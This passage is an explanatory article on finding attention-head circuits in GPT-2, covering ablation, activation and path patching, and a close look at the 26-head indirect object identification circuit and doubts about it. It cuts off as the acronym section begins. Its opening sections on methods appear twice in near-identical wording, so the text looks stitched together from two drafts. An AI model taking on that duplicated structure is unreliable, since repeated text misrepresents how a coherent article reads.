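# Attention heads shared between indirect object identification and other GPT-2 circuits

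## How a circuit is found in GPT-2, and what a list of heads records

GPT-2 is a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Given some text, each model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The models are small by current standards, so they are still widely used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside language models. Researchers in this field often look for circuits. A circuit is the subset of a model's components, and of the connections between them, that carries out one narrow task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift.

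Researchers have published circuits for several such tasks in GPT-2, and the circuits share some components. Most of these are attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier words to later ones. For example, some heads appear in both the circuit for naming the recipient of a gift and the circuit for completing an acronym. The model may have a modest stock of general-purpose parts that it reuses, but there are also more mundane explanations. Two long lists drawn from a small pool will overlap by chance, a head close to the output may have some effect on almost any answer, and two teams using the same search method may tend to find the same kinds of head.

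It matters which explanation is right. In the most pessimistic case that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) consider in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, a model handles each task in an idiosyncratic way, and a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

GPT-2 splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments. "Mary" is one token, while the year 1732 splits into "17" and "32". Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token and its position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, and every later component adds its output to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores, called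 logits, into probabilities.

Each layer holds a row of attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on a single position at a time. Only the heads move information between positions. If $x_i$ is the residual stream on entry to layer $i$, $h_{i,j}$ is head $j$ of that layer and $m_i$ is the output of its MLP, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i) + m_i$$

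A head has a QK (query and key) half, which determines where it attends, and an OV (output and value) half, which determines what it writes. The QK half computes a query at the current position and a key at the current and each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. The OV half takes a value from each position, weights it by the attention, transforms the result and adds it to the stream at the current position. An attention pattern therefore doesn't show what a head writes. Two heads can both attend to "Mary" while one raises the score of "Mary" and the other lowers it. The split also means that an early head can influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values.

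GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all, and GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 16, or 384. Heads are usually labeled by layer and then head, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9 (some papers write a9.h6). A label identifies a head only within its own model. OpenAI trained the two models separately, and the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary because their outputs are added together, so reordering them wouldn't change what the model computes. Layer 9 is also three quarters of the way up GPT-2 small but well below the middle of GPT-2 medium. Heads in the two models can therefore have the same role but different labels. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues found that heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 steer attention away from a repeated name, and GPT-2 small has no layer 12 or 13.

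### From one pair of prompts to a circuit

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". Completing it is called indirect object identification, or IOI, and the usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small. Since a difference of logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one on a prompt with that score.

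Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give two reasons to measure a head's effect by logit difference rather than by the probability of the right answer. A head that raises every name's logit equally cancels out of the logit difference, as it should, because it doesn't help the model choose between names. Probability can also hide heads that hurt the answer. In one of their experiments, the altered prompt had already lowered the right name's probability to 3%, so a harmful head could lower it by at most three more percentage points, and they noticed head 11.10 only after switching to logit difference.

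Other tasks need different scores. For predicting a later year, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) adds up the probabilities of all the valid end years and subtracts those of the invalid ones. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) subtracts the highest logit of any wrong letter from the logit of the right one. Effect sizes therefore can't be compared exactly across these papers.

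The crudest test of a head is ablation, which removes the head's output and measures the change in score. Setting the output to zero is easy, but later components may rely on the head's average output, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over other prompts, in their case sentences from the same template with three unrelated names in place of the original two. The average preserves what those sentences share, such as the information that a name comes next, but not which name it should be. Mean ablation can also test a finished circuit. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside theirs, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, a measure called faithfulness.

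Activation patching is more pointed, because the replacement comes from one particular prompt. Merullo and colleagues explain it with two sentences that differ in a single name. Applied to Mary and John, the pair is:

- Prompt A: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- Prompt B: the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave" (answer: John)

The researcher runs the model on A and saves the output of every component. The model normally favours "John" on B. The researcher then runs B again, but replaces one head's output with the output saved from A. If the score moves towards "Mary", that head carries some of the information that separates the two sentences. Repeating the swap for each of the 144 heads in turn measures how much each one affects the score.

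The map does not show by what route a head has its effect. An early head might matter a great deal and yet touch the answer only through some later head. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the two cases. It tests the path from a sender (here one head) to a receiver (the logits, or the queries, keys or values of some later heads), and in the version that Merullo and colleagues describe it takes four runs:

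1. Run the model on A and save everything.
2. Run it on B and save everything.
3. Run it on B with the sender's output from A. Hold every other head at its saved B output, so that the change cannot travel through them, and record what the receiver now computes.
4. Run it on B once more, set the receiver to that recorded value, let everything after it proceed normally, and measure the change in the score.

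Wang and colleagues began with the logits as the receiver and found a few late heads that act directly on the output. They then used the queries of the heads that raise the right name's logit as the receiver, found the heads that affect those queries, and kept working backwards to the early layers. They swapped in the opposite direction, from a sentence with three unrelated names into the IOI sentence, so an important head shows up as a drop. At each stage they also examined attention patterns and what the heads write, because patching alone measures a head's importance but reveals little about what it does.

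### Choices behind a list of heads

Patching can only detect a component whose output differs between the two prompts, so much of the result depends on how the prompts differ. Hanna and colleagues replace the last two digits of the start year with 01. The noun and the century stay the same, so the test can't detect a head that carries only those. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John" in IOI prompts, patching single heads with logit difference as the score found one of the three heads that normally copy the right name to the output. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, nearly every version of the test found all three.

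The list of heads in the acronym circuit also depends on which contrasts were used. García-Carrasco and colleagues list eight heads. Four stood out when the team changed the word whose initial comes next. The other four came from a second contrast, in which the team changed the earlier words, and three of these (2.2, 4.11 and 5.8) are also in the IOI circuit. If the team had stopped after the first contrast, the two tasks would appear to share three fewer heads.

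Researchers then need a cut-off to decide which heads belong in the circuit. Wang and colleagues included eight backup heads, which take over when the main copying heads are removed, because their effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary. Those eight are nearly a third of the 26 heads in the circuit. Merullo and colleagues instead keep the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching, however large or small their effects, which means seven or eight heads in a model of 384. They chose 2% because it was the smallest share that included the components they had identified for both of their tasks.

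A list of heads also leaves out where in the sentence each head acts. Strictly, the IOI circuit is a set of pairs of a head and a token position, and it contains 1.1% of all such pairs in the model. Without the positions, it is 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. If one task uses a head at a repeated name and another uses it at the final token, comparing the lists still counts the head as shared.

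MLPs are the other common omission. Wang and colleagues did not patch them, although ablating all of them after the first layer destroyed the model's performance on IOI. Merullo and colleagues followed the same procedure, so in both studies a "direct" path from a head to the output may run through MLPs. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested the MLPs and found that they did not matter for acronyms, which is plausible for a task that mostly moves letters between positions. For greater-than, Hanna and colleagues found that the MLPs of the last four layers perform most of the computation, so a comparison of heads alone omits the most important part of that circuit.

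Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven circuit papers, including those on IOI and greater-than, and found that no two matched. They also retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, but Miller and colleagues ablated the connections between components. The median score rose from about 87% to well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone separated the two names more strongly than the full model does. They think the ablation method partly defines the task. For example, the circuit has to work out that a name comes next under zero ablation, but not under mean ablation.

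The results of automated searches vary even more. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that the circuit found for greater-than in GPT-2 small varies widely with the search settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on IOI in the same model. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. I would not apply that figure to lists of heads, because GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections by Mahale's count and only 144 heads, so two circuits can share many heads but few connections. Differences in circuit size also lower the score. Some circuits had 10 connections and others 10,000, and a circuit of 10 that lay wholly inside one of 10,000 would score only 0.1%.

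## How a circuit is found in GPT-2, and what a list of heads records

GPT-2 is a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Given some text, each model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The models are tiny by current standards, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what happens inside language models, still use them often. These researchers commonly look for circuits. A circuit is the subset of a model's components, and of the connections between them, that carries out one narrow task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift.

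Researchers have published circuits for several such tasks in GPT-2, and some components appear in more than one circuit. Most of these shared components are attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier words to later ones. For example, the circuit for naming the recipient of a gift and the circuit for completing an acronym have some heads in common. The model may have a modest stock of general-purpose parts that it reuses, but the overlap could also have less interesting causes. Two long lists of heads from a small pool will overlap by chance, a head close to the output may have some effect on almost any answer, and two teams using the same search method may tend to find the same kinds of head.

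Which explanation is right affects how much circuits can help us understand a model. In the most pessimistic case that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) consider in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, a model handles every task in its own idiosyncratic way, and a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

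GPT-2 splits its input text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments. For example, "Mary" is one token, while the year 1732 splits into "17" and "32". Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token and its position. Every later component adds its output to the vector at each position, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

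Each layer holds a row of attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on a single position at a time. Only the heads move information between positions. If $x_i$ is the residual stream on entry to layer $i$, $h_{i,j}$ is head $j$ of that layer and $m_i$ is the output of its MLP, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i) + m_i$$

A head has two halves. The QK half (for query and key) determines where the head attends. It computes a query at the current position and a key at the current and each earlier one, and the better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. The OV half (for output and value) determines what the head writes. It takes a value from each position, weights it by the attention, transforms the result and adds it to the stream at the current position. Since the halves are separate, an attention pattern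 doesn't show what a head writes. Two heads can both attend to "Mary" while one raises the score of "Mary" and the other lowers it. The split also means that an early head can influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144, and GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 16, or 384. Heads are usually labeled by layer and then head number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9 (some papers write a9.h6). A label identifies a head only within its own model. OpenAI trained the two models separately, and the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary because their outputs are added together. Layer 9 is also three quarters of the way up GPT-2 small but well below the middle of GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues found the heads that steer attention away from a repeated name at 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13. GPT-2 small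 has no heads with those labels, since its last layer is 11.

### From one pair of prompts to a circuit

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". Predicting that name is called indirect object identification (IOI), and the usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small. A logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so on a prompt with that score the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

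Logit difference has two advantages over the probability of the right answer as a score. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, point out that a head which raises the logits of all names equally cancels out of the logit difference, as it should, because it doesn't help choose between them. Probability can also hide heads that hurt the answer. In one of their experiments, the altered prompt had already reduced the probability of the right name to 3%, so a harmful head could lower it by at most three percentage points. They missed head 11.10 when they used probability as the score, but logit difference detects it.

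Papers on other tasks use different scores. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) scores the prediction of a later year by adding up the probabilities of all the valid end years and subtracting those of the invalid ones. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit among the wrong letters. Because the scores differ, effect sizes can't be compared exactly across these papers.

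The crudest test of a head is ablation, which removes the head's output and measures how the score changes. Setting the output to zero is easy, but later components may rely on the head's average output, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over other prompts. Their prompts followed the same template but had three unrelated names in place of the original two. The average keeps information the prompts share, such as that a name comes next, but loses which name it should be. Mean ablation can also test a finished circuit. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their circuit, it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Researchers call this measure faithfulness.

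Activation patching is more pointed, because the replacement comes from one particular prompt. Merullo and colleagues explain it with two sentences that differ in a single name. Applied to Mary and John, the pair is:

- Prompt A: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- Prompt B: the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave" (answer: John)

The researcher runs the model on A and saves the output of every component. The model favours "John" when run on B without changes. The researcher then runs B again, but replaces one head's output with the output saved from A. If the score moves towards "Mary", that head carries some of the information that separates the two sentences. Repeating the swap for each of the 144 heads in turn measures each head's effect on the score.

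The map does not show by what route a head has its effect. An early head might matter a great deal and yet touch the answer only through some later head. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the two cases. It tests the path from a sender (here one head) to a receiver (the logits, or the queries, keys or values of some later heads), and in the version that Merullo and colleagues describe it takes four runs:

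1. Run the model on A and save everything.
2. Run it on B and save everything.
3. Run it on B with the sender's output from A. Hold every other head at its saved B output, so that the change cannot travel through them, and record what the receiver now computes.
4. Run it on B once more, set the receiver to that recorded value, let everything after it proceed normally, and measure the change in the score.

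Wang and colleagues began with the logits as the receiver and found a few late heads that act directly on the output. Some of these heads raise the logit of the right name, so they next made those heads' queries the receiver, found the earlier heads that affect them, and continued backwards to the early layers. They patched activations in the opposite direction, from a sentence with three unrelated names into the IOI sentence, so an important head shows up as a drop. They also examined attention patterns and what the heads write, because patching measures how much a head matters but reveals little about what it does.

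### Choices behind a list of heads

Patching can only detect a component whose output differs between the two prompts, so much of the result depends on how the prompts differ. Hanna and colleagues replace the last two digits of the start year with 01. The noun and the century stay the same, so the test can't detect a head that carries only those. For IOI, Zhang and Nanda first changed only the second "John". Patching single heads, with logit difference as the score, then flagged one of the three heads that normally copy the right name to the output. When they instead changed the two names in the first clause, nearly every version of the test found all three.

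García-Carrasco and colleagues list eight heads in the acronym circuit. They found four by changing the word whose initial comes next, and then the other four by changing the earlier words. Three of the second four (2.2, 4.11 and 5.8) are also in the IOI circuit, so the two tasks would appear to share three fewer heads if the team had made only the first change.

Researchers then have to choose a cut-off for including heads in the circuit. Wang and colleagues included eight backup heads, which take over when the main copying heads are removed, because their effect exceeded 2%, and they say that the choice was arbitrary. Those eight are nearly a third of the 26 heads in the circuit. Merullo and colleagues keep the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching, which in a model of 384 heads means seven or eight, regardless of how large their effects are. They chose 2% because it was the smallest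 share that included the components of both their circuits.

A list of heads also omits the token positions where each head acts. Strictly, the IOI circuit is a set of head and token-position pairs, and it contains 1.1% of all such pairs in the model. Without the positions, it is 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. If one task uses a head at a repeated name and another uses the same head at the final token, comparing the lists still counts that head as shared.

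MLPs are the other common omission. Wang and colleagues did not trace the MLPs' part in the circuit, although the model could no longer do IOI when they knocked out every MLP after the first layer. Merullo and colleagues followed the same procedure, so a "direct" path from a head to the output may run through MLPs in both studies. García-Carrasco and colleagues did test the MLPs and found that they did not matter for acronyms, which is plausible for a task that mostly moves letters from one place to another. For greater-than, however, Hanna and colleagues found that MLPs in the last four layers compute which years are later, and a comparison of heads alone leaves out that part of the circuit.

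Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier papers, including those on IOI and greater-than, and found that no two matched. They also retested the IOI circuit by ablating connections between components, whereas Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads. Their median score was well over 100%, compared with the original 87%, meaning that the circuit alone separated the two names more strongly than the full model does. They argue that the method partly defines the task. For example, zero ablation requires the circuit to work out that a name comes next, while mean ablation does not.

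Results from automated searches vary even more. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that the circuit found for greater-than in GPT-2 small varies widely with the search settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on IOI in the same model. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. That figure does not measure how many heads the circuits share. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections by Mahale's count but only 144 heads, so two circuits can share many heads and few connections. The figure also depends on circuit size. Some of the circuits had 10 connections and some had 10,000, and a circuit of 10 entirely inside one of 10,000 would score only 0.1% on this measure.

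Differences in method are least worrying when one team has used the same procedure on both tasks. Among the circuits below, this is true only of the one for coloured objects. Merullo and colleagues compared it with their own reconstruction of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium (GPT-2 small did the colour task too poorly to be worth tracing). The other comparisons, including the one with the pronoun circuit that Mathwin and colleagues published in 2023, use lists of heads from different teams.

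| Task | Example prompt and answer | Model | Method | Authors and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" → Mary | GPT-2 small | Path patching | Wang and colleagues, 2022 |
| Three-letter acronyms | "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (" → WVZ | GPT-2 small | Activation patching | García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2024 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" → 33 or later | GPT-2 small | Path patching | Hanna and colleagues, 2023 |
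| Gendered pronouns | A sentence about a named man or woman → he or she | GPT-2 small | Activation patching | Mathwin and colleagues, 2023 |
| Coloured objects | "a blue pencil, a black necklace … What color is the pencil?" → Blue | GPT-2 medium | Path patching | Merullo and colleagues, 2023 |

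## Indirect object identification: the 26 heads used as the reference list

Researchers still use Wang and colleagues' 2022 list of heads as a reference for GPT-2 small. *ObserverBench* (2026), which tests methods for predicting what an intervention will do to a model, takes its name movers, backup heads and negative heads from that list without changes. Teams that study other tasks in GPT-2 small compare their heads with the same list, so any weakness in it affects their comparisons.

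Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates and a list of 100 first names, each a single token. GPT-2 small scores the wrong name higher than the right one on only 0.7% of prompts. They proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the one that remains. The table shows what each of seven classes of heads does in this process for the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

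| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | steers the name movers away from the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9; fuzzier: 5.8, 5.9 | second "John" | "went" | passes on where the first "John" was |
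| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0; fuzzier: 0.10 | second "John" | first "John" | passes on where the first "John" was |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | records that "went" follows "John" |
| Backup name mover | most like name movers: 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10; others: 9.7, 10.2, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | takes over when the name movers are missing |

### From the output back to the repeated name

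Wang and colleagues found late heads that act directly on the logits. Three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, raise the logit of "Mary" relative to "John". At the final token they attend mainly to "Mary", and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit.

To check that these heads copy names, the team gave the OV half of each head the representation of one name, as if the head attended to nothing else. The copy score is how often that name then appeared among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was above 95% for all three name movers and under 20% for an average head. The score is useful for comparing tasks because it doesn't depend on where the head attends in an IOI sentence. A head with a high copy score should copy a name in any task where it attends to one.

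Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. With 11.10 already missing from the circuit, knocking out 10.7 as well raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07, so these heads work against the right answer. *ObserverBench* instead describes them as suppressing the competing name, which would help the model.

"Mary" and "John" are both names, so something else must make the name movers attend more to "Mary". Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They called these S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". When they patched all four at once with outputs from sentences about unrelated people, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

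S-inhibition heads attend from the final token to the second "John", with an average attention of 0.51. Wang and colleagues concluded that these heads send two signals to the name movers. The token signal identifies the repeated name, so the name movers attend less to that name wherever it occurs. The position signal identifies where the first "John" was, so the name movers attend less to that position, whichever name is there.

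To separate the signals, the team patched in S-inhibition outputs from altered prompts. Swapping the two names in the first clause reverses the position signal but leaves "John" as the repeated name. Using random names in the same places preserves the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses both. Combinations of these changes give six conditions, and the resulting logit differences roughly follow a simple sum:

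$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence.

| Position signal | Token signal | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Original | Unrelated | 2.45 | 2.31 |
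| Original | Reversed | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| Reversed | Original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Reversed | Unrelated | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The position signal has more than twice the weight of the token signal. Reversing only the position signal makes the model prefer "John", but reversing only the token signal does not. The position signal seems to encode relative position, because adding text at the start of the sentence barely changed the logit difference (3.57 against 3.56) as long as the two occurrences of "John" stayed the same distance apart. Wang and colleagues do not fully explain how the model encodes either signal.

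S-inhibition heads can read the repeated name directly from the second "John", but they don't attend to the first one, so other heads must supply its position. The team patched paths into the S-inhibition heads' values and found four heads with a significant effect. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first, and the team called these duplicate-token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John".

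That second pattern is typical of an induction head. An induction head normally finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it, which here would mean predicting "went" after the second "John". In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use the output of 5.5 and 6.9 as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues supported this by patching the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads together. Patching in outputs with an altered position signal caused at least 88% of the drop that patching the S-inhibition heads caused, compared with less than 8% for outputs with a different repeated name in the same position.

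An induction head can only find "went" if something has marked it as the word after "John". Heads 2.2 and 4.11 do this by attending from "went" to the token before it. The team found them by patching paths into the induction heads' keys at that position. Both heads also attend most strongly to the previous token in random text.

Wang and colleagues used different evidence to identify the three heads with fuzzier attention, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, namely their effect on the S-inhibition heads' keys. They think these three heads amplify the position signal. Head 5.8 attends to "went" more than to any other word except the first in the text, but that attention is still below 0.1. Head 5.9 also attends to words before the first "John", and 0.10 spreads some attention over the words in between.

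Head 0.10 has a fuzzy attention pattern, but knocking it out had a larger effect than knocking out 3.0, whose pattern is clean. With the other two duplicate-token heads already out of the circuit, knocking out 0.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.66 to 0.60, while the equivalent test of 3.0 lowered it from 1.05 to 0.60.

The early heads are the least thoroughly validated. For lack of time, Wang and colleagues did not check the weights of the duplicate-token heads to see whether they match identical tokens and copy positions, and they did not work out how an induction head's output comes to serve as a pointer. They also nearly overlooked both classes. In an early version of the work, they ablated heads by replacing their outputs with an average over other IOI prompts. Both classes seemed to matter little, because the average removed the information about which name was repeated but kept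 the information that one was. They fixed this by averaging over the three-name sentences instead.

Some behavioural evidence also suggests that the model relies on detecting the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" a second time, the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts.

### The backup heads

Most classes contain several heads that seem to do the same thing, so Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers identified them with a second round of path patching to the logits.

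The eight backup name movers are the heads from this second round that belonged to no other class and had an effect above the arbitrary 2% cut-off. Wang and colleagues say that the exact choice of backup heads makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. If so, the circuit's behavior can't show that these eight are the right ones.

The backup heads also behave differently from one another. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resemble ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and write both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mostly writes "John". Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". According to the paper's main text it copies that name, but according to the appendix it writes negatively, which is more consistent with the head raising the logit difference. Finding a backup head in another task's circuit is therefore weak evidence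 of shared copying, unless it is one of the four similar to ordinary name movers.

Part of the recovery came from heads outside this class. After the knockout, the negative name movers pushed less against the right answer, and 10.7 even began to push towards it. Wang and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the model learns to work without them.

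Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a different explanation. Removing a component completely gives only one data point, which can't distinguish a spare that switches on in an emergency from a component that was responding all along. They instead vary the strength of an upstream signal in steps. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1 the signal is intact, at 0 it no longer separates the two possible answers, and at −1 it favours the wrong one. They then measure the contribution $E$ of a downstream component $r$ at each dose, and fit a line:

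$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the upstream signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if its slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, meaning that it contributes less as the upstream signal gets stronger. The contribution of a spare that switches on would instead stay flat until the signal fell below some level, and then rise.

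Most of their evidence comes from larger models classifying statements as true or false. In those models, 68 of the 81 downstream components they tested fitted a line with a reliable slope. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, their intervention could reach ten heads. Seven of them fitted such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

On this account, the name movers already suppress a backup head in the intact model, and knocking them out ends that suppression. It would then not be surprising to find a "backup" head active in another task with no heads removed. Wang and colleagues named these heads for how they found them, and the name may be a poor guide to what the heads normally do. However, three of the ten heads did not fit the line, so the explanation may not cover the whole class.

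### How firm the list is

The circuit's average logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which gives the 87% faithfulness figure. The paper isn't entirely consistent, because an appendix table for the test of head 9.9 lists the intact circuit's score as 2.62, which would be 74% of the full model's.

Faithfulness also varies widely between prompts, which the average doesn't show. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of prompts could span 50 percentage points of faithfulness, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The score divides by the full model's logit difference, so it becomes very large when that difference is close to zero. The average also depends on the method and the wording of the prompts. It is higher if the researcher computes a percentage for each prompt before averaging, and higher for sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than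 "When Mary and John". It is lower if the replacement outputs come from a single other prompt instead of an average over many.

A high faithfulness score would not single out these 26 heads. Wang and colleagues also tested a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, made up of the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, and the two clearest heads from each of the induction and duplicate-token classes. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, and by this measure it was at least as faithful as the 26-head circuit.

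The argument for the longer list is based on completeness. A circuit is complete if removing heads from it has the same effect as removing them from the full model. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads from both and compared the resulting logit differences. The gap between the two, called the incompleteness score, should be small for every set. There are too many sets to test them all, so they tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built by a greedy search, which repeatedly removes whichever of a few sampled heads changes the score most.

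The full circuit did well on the random sets and on whole classes, and the naive circuit did much worse. Greedy search found serious gaps in both. For the full circuit, the incompleteness score reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference (the faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence). One of the sets it found contained heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, which come from three classes. The authors could not identify what the circuit was missing.

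The circuit and the full model differ only in the components outside the circuit, so a large gap means that some of those components matter once the set is removed. There is direct evidence that each head on the IOI list plays a part in the task, but other heads may also contribute in ways that the search missed. Counting the heads that IOI shares with another task could therefore understate the true overlap.

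The list may also be too long. In their minimality test, Wang and colleagues looked for conditions under which each head matters by removing some other heads first, then measuring the effect of removing that one. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, but this is a low threshold. Removing 9.0 or 11.9 lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after all the name movers and negative heads had been removed. The test also counts changes in either direction, so 9.6 passed even though removing it after the other two name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

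*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied stricter statistical tests to the connections in the IOI circuit, which failed two of them. It failed minimality because the researchers could remove a few connections with little effect on performance. A single insignificant connection is enough to fail that test. The circuit also failed independence, which requires that knocking out the circuit leave nothing relevant to the model's answer. Of the circuits that researchers had found in trained language models, only the induction circuit passed both tests.

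The number of heads differs between versions of the work. The abstracts on the workshop page and the ICLR 2023 conference page give 28 heads in seven classes, while the abstract of the full paper gives 26. The heads named in the paper add up to 26, so 26 is the number to use in comparisons. The abstracts that give 28 don't list the two extra heads.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer at the final token. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads with outputs from a second prompt and counted how often the model's answer changed to match that prompt. They tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. In GPT-2 small, three of the four S-inhibition heads were enough, and no single head or pair among all 144 heads was. The S-inhibition heads still depend on earlier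 heads for the position signal and on the name movers to turn it into an answer, so the other heads on the 26-head list aren't redundant.

He and colleagues ran the same search on five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differed from one another only in their random training seed. All five did the task almost perfectly, but in each one a single pair of heads was enough. Retraining a model can therefore change how many heads carry the answer, even when its accuracy hardly changes. The list of 26 heads describes the one copy of GPT-2 small that OpenAI released, which the acronym, greater-than and pronoun studies also used.

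## Three-letter acronyms: copying heads without inhibition heads

After the text "The Cane Knee Lender (", GPT-2 small should write C, then K, then L. As in IOI, the answer is already in the prompt and the model has to copy it to the end. But here the model has to copy all three candidate letters in order, whereas in IOI it has to reject the repeated name and copy the other one.

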